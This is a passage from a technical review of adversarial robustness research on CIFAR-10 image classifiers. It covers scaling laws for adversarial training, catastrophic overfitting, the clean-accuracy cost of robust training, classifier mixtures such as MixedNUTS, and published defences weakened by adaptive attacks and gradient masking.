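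Image quality clearly matters, but Huang and colleagues suspect that it is not the main reason for the gain. They cite evidence that generated pictures are easier to classify than real ones. They also found that a WideResNet-28-10 needed 14 independent directions in its internal activations to preserve 99% of its clean accuracy after training on the original images, and 11 after training with generated ones. It is reasonable to guess that cleaner examples teach a simpler rule that is harder to disturb, but a difference of three directions is weak evidence for this.

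The benefit of generated images is probably real rather than a result of weak testing. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed to have mathematical guarantees, reports that generated images raise the share of test images guaranteed to be labelled correctly, in some cases by 8 points. Because the guarantee is mathematical, no attack can lower that share.

### Scaling laws and the predicted ceiling

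To test how far more data and larger networks can help, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the images by using seven generator settings. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. The settings had FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65.

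They then fitted formulas to the test loss under attack. For perfect generated images, one of them is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The last term, 0.48, stays however large both become.

The exponents are small, so the terms shrink slowly. Halving the first term takes a network about 18 times as large, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so halving both terms takes about 370 times as much.

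The formula predicts loss, and the team used a straight line fitted to their results to convert it into accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

With unlimited weights and perfect images, the predicted L is 0.48 and the predicted accuracy is 89.8%, a ceiling close to the level the team estimated for people in a small study. Reaching human level would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The network with 73.71% robust accuracy took a little over 10^21 operations.

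The ceiling is much less certain than the finding that progress is slow. The largest training runs behind the fit used about 2.5 × 10^20 operations, so the estimate for human level extends the curve to more than a billion times as many. A second formula, which fits the results for poor-quality images better, gives a remaining loss of 0.52, which the same conversion turns into a ceiling of about 87%. Both formulas' ceilings assume perfect images. For a real generator with an FID of 1.76, the first formula gives a remaining loss of 0.56, which implies a ceiling of about 84%. The formulas describe only this training method, and a better one could change the curve.

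The laws were useful within the range of the experiments, where they indicated that the 2023 record network, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it saw. With the same computation, the team trained a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million weights on more images. Its robust accuracy was 71.59%, almost a point higher than the record network's. The team used more computation for the network that reached 73.71%. It had 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different generated images and the original photographs.

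### Cheaper training and its sudden collapse

The repeated PGD steps take up most of the computation in adversarial training, so replacing them with one step of the fast gradient sign method makes training faster. This works for a while but then often fails abruptly, a problem researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the failure closely in a ResNet-18. In one run, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass through the training images. To see what happened in between, Pan saved the weights every 100 batches in another run and compared the last healthy version with the next one:

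| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten PGD steps | 44% | 11% |
| Agreement between one-step and PGD directions (1 = same direction) | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The third row explains the other two. The single gradient no longer points towards harmful changes, so the one-step attack produces images that are easy to classify. Training on those images is almost the same as training on unaltered ones, so clean accuracy rises and robustness collapses. This effect, called gradient masking, also makes weak tests unreliable. Robust accuracy measured with a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% during the collapse.

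Training does not repair the damage because the damage barely changes the training loss. Pan kept a running average of the weights, which changes more slowly than the weights and stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy.

Pan's remedy, from November 2026, tests the network after each pass through the training data, using 1,000 held-out images attacked with ten steps of PGD. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best so far, the method replaces the network's weights with their running average. It also adds terms to the loss that keep the network's outputs on unaltered and attacked images close together. The trained network reaches 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, the highest of the fast methods compared, though the next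 best reached 50.10%.

None of the four runs with resets collapsed, while two of the four without them did. Pan notes that zero collapses in four runs is still consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. A run takes about 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 hours for multi-step training. The multi-step method reaches 50.49% if it also averages the weights and 44.33% if it does not, so averaging mattered far more in this comparison than the number of attack steps.

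### The position in late 2026

The 73.71% network was still first in an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench table. In July, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust networks on the same table and found none published after 2024. In October, *Lipschitz Thinking* described the 2024 result as the state of the art. MeanSparse has a higher AutoAttack figure but ranks second because a better-suited attack lowers it to 73.10%.

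At least one network outside the table has done better. Wu and colleagues trained a large vision transformer with TRADES and generated images, and it reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. Its lead of 1.26 points is modest, but because it is not a convolutional network, the result suggests that convolution is not essential to robustness on small images. The transformer needed long training; a smaller version scored 71.31% after the usual 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images each.

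The advances of 2026 are small for convolutional networks. In February, Huang and colleagues found a second use for diffusion models. While a diffusion model removes noise from a picture, its internal activations carry information about what the picture shows. Their method adds a term to the training loss that pulls the classifier's activations on an attacked image towards the diffusion model's activations on the original. The finished classifier runs without the diffusion model, so it is no slower.

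With 20 million generated images, the added term raised a WideResNet-28-10 from 67.31% to 67.86%. The gain was larger with less data, as a WideResNet-34-10 trained only on the original images went from 55.27% to 57.71%. The diffusion model's images probably provide part of what its activations do. Using activations from a similar network trained to classify noisy images, rather than remove the noise, gave a worse result than adding no term.

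In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) claim a larger saving. They add random noise to each image and then smooth it with a filter that preserves edges, in training and in use. They report a robust accuracy 0.6 points above the previous record, with about 35% of the training computation. The randomness makes this result hard to compare with the others, because an attacker cannot know which noise the network will add. On a small WideResNet-28-4, the filter and noise raised accuracy under ordinary AutoAttack from 58.28% to 67.24%, but a version of AutoAttack designed for random defences reduced it to 62.36%, removing more than half of the apparent gain. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness at test time, since adaptive attacks have often broken them.

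## What robust training costs on unaltered images

The leading robust network, a WideResNet-94-16, is 1.10 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the standard WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench, and 5.82 points less accurate than the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which reaches 99.50%. The natural comparison would be an ordinarily trained WideResNet-94-16, but nobody seems to have published its accuracy.

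### Ninety-eight robust networks against ordinary ones

Bunzel built VanillaBench to measure how much robust training lowers accuracy on unaltered images across the whole leaderboard. Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new network with earlier robust ones, so readers can't tell whether a clean accuracy of 84% is 2 points or 10 points below what ordinary training would have given.

The benchmark compares the clean accuracy of each of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks tested at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 with several references from ordinary networks. Most of these come from Papers with Code, a site that collects published results. For the architecture comparison, Bunzel matched the robust networks by hand to ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The 98 networks average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy.

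| Ordinary reference | Accuracy of the reference | Mean clean-accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best published network | 99.50% | 12.01 points |
| Best published by the robust network's year | 99.50% (median) | 11.92 points |
| Median published network | 98.90% | 11.41 points |
| Matching architecture (96 networks) | 96.00% (median) | 7.59 points |
| Matching architecture, exact matches only (41 networks) | 96.00% (median) | 7.92 points |

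These figures come from the paper's tables. Some of its chart captions contradict them, including one that puts every robust network below 64% clean accuracy.

The average hides a wide spread. Measured against the best ordinary network, the largest cost is 54.77 points, for the five-layer network described earlier. The ten most robust networks average 93.65%, a cost of 5.85 points. Two of those ten are mixtures that contain an ordinary network, and without them the cost is about 6.2 points. (The ranking puts MeanSparse first because it uses that network's uncorrected AutoAttack score.)

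Robust training lowers accuracy on unaltered images less under the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Twenty networks trained for that limit average 91.79% on these images, 7.71 points below the best ordinary network and 3.50 below an ordinary network of matching architecture. The limit is much tighter, since an attacker who spreads the change evenly over all 3,072 colour values can move each by only about 2.3 levels. One of the twenty scores 0.40 points higher than its ordinary match, but that match is approximate.

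### How far to trust the comparisons

Of the 96 architecture matches at 8/255, 55 are approximations. For example, VanillaBench compares a robustly trained WideResNet-70-16 with an ordinary WideResNet-40-8, which is much smaller and has an accuracy of 95.34%. An ordinary WideResNet-70-16 might be more accurate, in which case robust training lowers accuracy by more than this comparison shows. The average drop is similar for the exact matches, though, so the approximations probably don't distort the overall figure much.

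Comparing a robust network with an ordinary one of the same architecture has problems too. Bunzel lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 at 96.0%, while the copy on RobustBench scores 94.78%, a difference of 1.22 points. Many of the robust networks were also trained on extra photographs or generated images that their ordinary matches never had, which probably makes the loss of accuracy from robust training look smaller than it is.

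The 99.50% reference differs from most of the robust networks in more than its training method. VanillaBench does not name the network behind it, but the best result of 2019, 99.37%, came from BiT-L, a large network first trained on a huge collection of other photographs. The benchmark also lists 99.50% as the best result without extra data. I would give that label little weight, because Bunzel took it from the site and warns that it may be unreliable, and because the ordinary WideResNets in the comparison reach only about 96%.

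The 12.01 points therefore combine the accuracy lost to robust training with the benefits of pretraining and newer designs. They are useful for choosing between available networks, but the 7.59 points are closer to the effect of robust training itself.

### The same network trained both ways

Training one architecture twice removes most of these problems. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, did so with a small ResNet at three ℓ∞ budgets, using each budget for both training and testing:

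| Budget | Clean accuracy | Clean-accuracy cost | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.20% | – | below 1% at all three budgets |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 2.56 points | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 5.66 points | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 12.63 points | 41.93% |

Each doubling of the budget slightly more than doubled the loss in clean accuracy. At a budget of 8/255, training on batches of half attacked and half unaltered images raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%. The drop in robust accuracy offset most of the gain in clean accuracy.

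Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained a WideResNet-40-10 normally and adversarially. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell 10.30 points with adversarial training, from 93.81% to 83.51%. Together with the 11.02-point drop for the ResNet-18 described earlier, this suggests that basic adversarial training on the original 50,000 images lowers accuracy by 10 to 13 points. The average drop in VanillaBench is smaller, probably because many of its networks had better training methods or more images.

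### An argument that the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues argue that some of the cost may come from the task itself, so that no training method could remove it. Their example has one strong feature and many weak ones, which act together as a second feature. With 900 weak features, the arithmetic is simple:

- The label is +1 or −1, with equal probability.
- The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise.
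- Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +0.1 or −0.1 to match the label.
- The attacker may shift every feature by up to 0.2.

A single weak feature has the correct sign only about 54% of the time. Averaging all 900 keeps the mean at 0.1 but reduces the standard deviation to 1/30, or 0.033. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the correct sign 99.87% of the time.

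The attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.2 towards the wrong label, which moves its centre from 0.1 to −0.1. The average of the weak features then gives the correct label only 0.13% of the time. The same shift moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.8 but doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

No combination of the features avoids this. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has to follow the weak features in at least four fifths of the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong. The attacker can shift the weak features to create the same disagreement in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right. These inputs look the same as the earlier ones, so the classifier again follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time, and is now wrong when it does. It can be right in at most one fifth of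 the 95%, or 19%. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% under attack. More training data would not change these limits.

The proof shows that such tasks exist, but not that CIFAR-10 is one of them, though the relabelling experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks use faint patterns much like the weak features. How much accuracy a network must lose without these patterns depends on how often the robust evidence in a photograph is enough to classify it correctly. If the strong feature were right 99.9% of the time instead of 95%, a classifier could ignore the weak ones and lose almost no accuracy.

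### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues argue that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each CIFAR-10 image to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest distance was 0.212 (about 54 levels) between two training images and 0.220 (about 56 levels) between a test image and a training image. Both are well above the 8 levels by which an attacker can change each colour value.

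Suppose a classifier picks the class that contains the nearest image. A training photograph of a cat, altered by up to 8 levels, is within 8 levels of the original and at least 46 levels from any training image of another class. Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier of this kind is perfectly accurate and robust whenever the classes are at least twice the budget apart, which is 16 levels here. The proof does not cover the example with strong and weak features, because the two classes in that example overlap.

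They also showed that a real network can represent such a classifier. A WideResNet-40-10 whose training data included the test images scored 100.00% on them unaltered and 99.99% under attack.

Neither result shows that a network could learn to do this for new images. The nearest-image rule works perfectly only if the classifier already has access to every image that can occur, and the WideResNet had been given the correct labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances between existing images guarantee nothing about all possible images.

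One of their checks shows that the distances are weak evidence about what a network can learn. When they gave the images random labels, the smallest distances between differently labelled images fell to 0.125 and 0.098, or about 32 and 25 levels. Both are still above 16 levels, so a perfectly robust classifier exists for the random labels too, though no network could predict such labels for new images.

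Samples from the strong-and-weak example would also pass the distance test. Two samples with 900 weak features almost always differ by more than 2, ten times the attacker's limit, in at least one of those features. Even among 60,000 samples, there would almost certainly be no closer pair with different labels. The trade-off is still proven in that example, so passing the test does not rule one out. The distances do rule out one simple explanation for the lower accuracy on unaltered images, that attacks at 8/255 can turn one CIFAR-10 image into another from a different class.

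### Evidence that some of the cost is avoidable

Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy on unaltered images to poor generalisation. Their adversarially trained network correctly labelled 99.84% of unaltered training images but 83.51% of test images, a difference of 16.33 points, compared with 6.19 points for the ordinary network. They also added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to a network trained with TRADES at β = 3. Accuracy rose from 85.55% to 86.43% on unaltered images and from 46.63% to 49.01% under PGD. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise well.

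Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that some of the attacks used in training may reduce clean accuracy without adding robustness. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out the training images that it labelled correctly but could mislabel after a change of less than one level. Weakening the attacks on these images during training barely affected the network's final robustness, and a suitable weaker setting improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

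The RobustBench leaderboard supports the same conclusion. The leading network from 2024 has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, up from 87.14% for the 2018 network, and its robust accuracy is almost 30 points higher. Much of the early loss of clean accuracy therefore came from the methods, networks and data of the time. None of these results rules out a smaller, unavoidable loss.

### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

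Another approach is to keep two networks and combine their answers. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, paired an ordinary ResNet-152, pretrained on a large dataset, with a robust variant of WideResNet-70-16. For each class, the mixture computes

(1 − α) · g(x) + α · h(x)

where g(x) is the ordinary network's probability for the class, h(x) is the robust network's, and α is a weight between 0.5 and 1. The class with the highest total wins.

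MixedNUTS relies on robust networks tending to have a larger gap between the scores of their top two classes when they are right than when they are wrong. This tendency holds even when the right answer is for an attacked image and the wrong one is for an unaltered image. Ordinary networks can be extremely confident in wrong answers under attack, so MixedNUTS discards the ordinary network's confidence, giving its top class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. It also transforms the robust network's scores to widen large gaps and shrink small ones.

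On CIFAR-10, α is 0.999, so the ordinary network's vote adds just 0.001 to one class. This is enough to decide close cases, as two invented pictures of a cat show:

| | Robust network, adjusted | Ordinary network | Mixture's totals | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | dog 0.3004, cat 0.3000 | cat | dog 0.3001, cat 0.3007 | cat |
| Attacked image | cat 0.90, dog 0.05 | dog | cat 0.8991, dog 0.0510 | cat |

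The method needs no further training. Bai and colleagues attacked a set of images and searched 512 combinations of settings for the transformation. They considered only combinations that left 98.5% of the robust network's correct answers under attack with a large enough lead to override the ordinary network. From these, they chose the one that let the ordinary network override the most mistakes by the robust network on unaltered images.

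| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Weights | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.50% | 0.00% | 232.3 million | 30.00 billion |
| Robust network | 93.27% | 71.07% | 267.2 million | 121.02 billion |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | 499.5 million | 151.02 billion |

Compared with the robust network alone, the mixture correctly classifies 192 more of the 10,000 images when they are unaltered and 136 fewer when they are attacked. It needs about 25% more computation and almost twice as many weights. Its accuracy on unaltered images is still 3.31 percentage points below the ordinary network's, because the robust network sometimes gives wrong answers with high confidence.

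Fixing the ordinary network's vote at 0 or 1 could cause gradient masking, so Bai and colleagues computed gradients from a smooth substitute for the mixture and used them to attack the real mixture. This stronger test gave the 69.71% figure. A second method of working around the missing gradients gave 70.08%, and the gradient-free Square Attack found no failures that the other attacks had missed.

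*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) describes an earlier mixture, which uses a third, trained network to help combine the other two. The mixture reaches 95.23% on unaltered images and 68.06% under attack. Its clean accuracy is the highest of the 98 networks in VanillaBench, and so it has the smallest loss of clean accuracy there, 4.27 points. Bunzel credits that figure to MixedNUTS.

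Mixtures also make the balance easier to adjust. Changing it requires only a new search over the settings, whereas TRADES requires training a new network for each value of β. In a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, MixedNUTS had higher robust accuracy than TRADES networks with similar clean accuracy. However, the large vision transformer that Wu and colleagues trained has higher clean and robust accuracy than MixedNUTS, so a single network can also improve both.

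## Defences whose reported accuracy did not last

Bai and colleagues attacked MixedNUTS through a smooth substitute because many earlier defences had seemed robust until someone attacked them in the right way. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting altered images in 2017, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle of new defences and attacks that break them. Two large re-tests, in 2018 and 2020, attacked 22 published defences in total and weakened 20 of them.

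The most common cause was gradient masking, which hides harmful changes from gradient attacks without removing them.

### A staircase in one dimension

In an invented example, an image has a single colour value and a network gives it a single score, positive for "cat" and negative for "dog". If the attacker changes the value by x levels, the score is 1.1 − 0.2x. The slope is −0.2 everywhere, so a gradient attack keeps raising x, and the answer becomes "dog" once x passes 5.5, well within a budget of 8.

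Now add a defence that rounds x down to an even number before the network computes its score. The score becomes a staircase with steps two levels wide:

| Change x, in levels | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Original slope | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Score with the defence | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Slope with the defence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

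Because the slope is zero, a PGD attack that starts at x = 1 stays there, and the tester counts the image as robust. But every change of 6 levels or more still produces "dog", so the defence has moved the edge of the harmful region by only half a level. A random guess between −8 and +8 would succeed one time in eight, more often than following the gradient.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three ways in which a defence's design can cause this. Steps or numerical errors can make the gradient zero or wrong, as on the staircase. Randomness can make it different each time. A very long chain of computations can make it vanishingly small or enormous. They also list five warning signs:

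- One gradient step does more damage than many.
- An attack without access to the weights does more damage than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds harmful changes that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

These five signs can reveal masking, but their absence does not rule it out. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound, although some cases of masking do not show them.

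### How evaluators find the hidden direction

On the staircase, an evaluator can compute the score with the defence in place but take the slope from the original line. Starting at x = 1 with steps of 2, the attack then reaches 3, 5 and 7, where the answer is "dog". Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Many defences clean up an image before classifying it but change it only slightly, so the evaluator can often compute the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. The evaluator must still use the real defence to compute the scores. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation for the scores as well, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

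If a defence uses randomness, a gradient from one random draw may be useless for the next. The evaluator therefore averages the gradient over many draws before each step, a method called expectation over transformation.

A third approach needs no gradients. To estimate the slope at x = 1, the evaluator can compare the staircase's scores at x = −1 and x = 3, which are 1.5 and 0.7. The score falls by 0.8 over 4 levels, which recovers the slope of −0.2. The two points must be far enough apart to span a step, since the scores at x = 0.9 and x = 1.1 are the same.

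Often the evaluator also has to design an attack for the particular defence. For example, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines a detector that adds noise to an image and checks how the network's scores change. The original paper on the detector reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Ordinary PGD makes a network unusually confident in its wrong answer, and the detector detected this. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of a genuine photograph from another class. The detector then caught 10% to 17% of the attacks, depending on its settings. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none.

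### The re-tests of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical guarantee. Seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers' new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

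By 2020, nearly all papers proposing a new defence included attacks adapted to that defence. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 such defences from leading conferences and substantially weakened every one. They chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often defences fail. However, they reported every defence they selected, and they needed no new attack techniques.

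The main CIFAR-10 results show how far accuracy fell. The ℓ∞ budget is about 8/255 in every row except ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01 (about 2.5/255).

| Defence | Re-test | Original accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 2018 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
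| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net | 2020 | about 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 2020 | about 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding therefore changes in steps as the colour value changes. Athalye and colleagues used a continuous approximation of these steps when they computed the gradient, and accuracy fell to zero. The original paper contained one of the warning signs. Images computed on a different network had reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, had left it at 80%.

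In k-Winners-Take-All, each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps up and down and the gradient at any one point is a poor guide to the wider trend, as the designers intended. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step of their attack.

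The error-correcting codes defence combines many small classifiers, each answering a different yes-or-no question about the image. The original paper reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that large can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier could do better than about 10%. The attack must therefore have been faulty, and the cause was a numerically unstable series of logarithms in the implementation.

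Some defences failed for reasons unrelated to hidden gradients. Ensemble diversity trains several networks to disagree about the less likely classes, and the attacks in its original evaluation stopped too early. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Taking more steps then lowered it to 10%, and making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and works back towards the original, lowered it to 0%.

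Several defences, including ME-Net, thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All, made networks less accurate under attack when added to adversarial training. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept 32% accuracy with adversarial training, while the same ResNet-18 keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone. These defences probably weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist strong attacks. Mixup inference, which blends each image with others before classifying it, did not lower accuracy under attack, but its apparent gain of about 14 points over the undefended network shrank to 1.4.

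### Corrections on the leaderboard

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate an attack designed for a particular defence. AutoAttack is automatic by design, so RobustBench lists a second figure beside its result, the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. For most networks the two are the same or nearly so. The exceptions include four entries whose designs interfere with the standard attacks:

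| Defence | Network it started from | Defence under AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a variant of WideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural-ODE defence on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All on DenseNet-121 | – | 18.50% | 7.40% |

Square Attack had already lowered the k-Winners-Take-All network's accuracy more than any other attack. Thirty runs of Square Attack and one run of Auto-PGD together lowered it to 7.40%. The 0.16% figure from 2020 is for a different network.

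The neural-ODE defence adds a block that solves a differential equation and is designed to make small disturbances die away. An attacker can bypass the block by computing the image changes on the network without it, then submitting the altered images to the full defence. Together, this attack and AutoAttack reduced the defence's accuracy to 64.20%.

The MeanSparse correction matters most because it determines which defence ranks first. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) starts from a finished, adversarially trained network and measures the mean and spread of each feature map over the training images. It then replaces values close to the mean with the mean itself and leaves all others unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class but give an attacker something to exploit. On the smaller network in the table, clean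 accuracy barely changed, from 93.27% to 93.24%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose by about one percentage point.

MeanSparse replaces a range of values with one value, so the gradient across that range is zero. Amini and colleagues gave this as a reason to add the operation after training rather than during it, but the zero gradient also obstructs attacks that rely on gradients. When evaluators ran Auto-PGD with an approximate gradient, the larger network's accuracy under attack fell from 75.28% to 73.10%. This is 0.61 points below the same network before MeanSparse was added, so MeanSparse no longer holds the record.

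All three defences for which the original network's accuracy is known now score below that network. MeanSparse scores 0.61 points lower, which is too small a gap to show that it does harm, since the original network has probably not been tested against an equally strong attack. But there is no longer any evidence that MeanSparse improves accuracy.

RobustBench's rules are meant to exclude defences that its standard test, AutoAttack, cannot evaluate properly. Croce and colleagues require a network to have gradients that are generally not zero, to give the same output every time for the same image, and to reach its answer without running an optimisation. MeanSparse satisfies these rules because most of its gradients remain usable. The leaderboard also flags entries whose AutoAttack result may be unreliable. It flags k-Winners-Take-All and the neural-ODE defence, but neither MeanSparse entry.

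Gradient masking can occur even in networks whose output has no sudden jumps. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes ordinary classifiers with a small, smooth convolutional network added in front. These models withstood PGD and AutoAttack's gradient attacks, including FAB, but other attacks showed that they were not robust. On CIFAR-10, a randomised ensemble of such models, built with adversarially trained classifiers, had 90.8% accuracy under the full AutoAttack but 18.2% under an attack designed for it. RobustBench's rules would exclude the ensemble because it is randomised, but not necessarily a single model of this kind.

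### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any adversarial training, and about 78% with a light form of it. The second figure would have been a record by more than 4 points. The defence works in three steps:

1. It makes four versions of the image, at resolutions from 32×32 down to 4×4, and adds random noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour. The network receives all four at once.
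2. A simple classifier reads the class from each of many layers inside the network. An attack on the final answer usually leaves the earlier layers' answers correct.
3. The defence adjusts these classifiers' scores so that none can dominate, and then takes the third-highest score for each class instead of the average. One badly fooled classifier cannot decide the result.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three such networks for their best results. They also found that optimising an image against the defence produced changes people could interpret, such as recognisable features of the target class. They took this as a sign of real robustness, because changes that fool a standard network usually look like noise.

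The evidence for a record was weak from the start. Both headline figures came from only 128 test images. The 78% corresponds to 100 correct answers, and sampling error alone would allow a true value from about 71% to 85%, a range that includes the existing record of 73.71%.

In November, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that an attack designed for the defence reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. Fort could not reproduce the result and found an error in their code, which *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes in detail. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round to 8 levels, but it measured that change from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. The largest total change was therefore 8 levels after one round,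 15.8 after two and 23.6 after three, and could reach 160 after 20. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues acknowledged the error in December, within days of Fort finding it.

The corrected version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* repeats the test within the proper limit and reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 62% to 11%. So the defence retains some robustness, as Fort had argued, but most of the measured accuracy was still due to masking. Interpretable changes are therefore not enough to show that a defence is robust.

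Fort objects that the evaluators tested a quick demonstration version. A stronger version kept more than 20% accuracy against Fort's own attack within the limit on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Fort calls this figure preliminary. The original paper had claimed 46% to 48%.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the defence. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience a picture of a house that had been altered within the attack limit and that the defence had labelled "road". When asked to choose from a short list of classes, most people also chose "road". If this happened often, the standard test would underestimate the defence. However, the evidence comes from only two pictures and a short list of answers, so it shows only that this can happen.

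Defences that clean images with a diffusion model also proved weaker than first reported. They add noise to an attacked image, then use the model to remove it, aiming to remove the attacker's changes too. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of robustness testing, reports that Kassis and colleagues re-tested these defences in 2025. They found that earlier evaluations had computed the gradients through the diffusion model incorrectly and had used too few random draws. When they fixed both problems, the reported robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several cleaned copies.

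Mathematical guarantees would avoid such reversals. Randomised smoothing provides them by combining a network's answers on many noisy copies of an image, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that these guarantees typically do not cover even all the changes too small for a person to notice. They also require a lot of computation.

### Whether the benchmark is a guide to practice

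Even an accurate robustness figure may be of little use in judging how a defence would handle real attacks. Lorenz and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are unrealistically strong. In their experiments, simple detection programs and human observers could pick out almost all the altered images. Other attacks had similar success rates and were much harder to detect. They also argue that CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to larger photographs, because gradient-based changes seem to become easier to detect as resolution increases.

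AutoAttack is not designed to avoid detection, so a high detection rate against it does not show that a detector would stop an attack that is. The detector that went from catching 71.4% of attacks to none shows how far detection can fall. A person who notices that a picture has been altered may also still see a cat in it, and the network's answer of "dog" would still be wrong.

A method that ranks high on CIFAR-10 may not work on full-size photographs, or against an attacker who can do something other than change each colour value by up to 8 levels.

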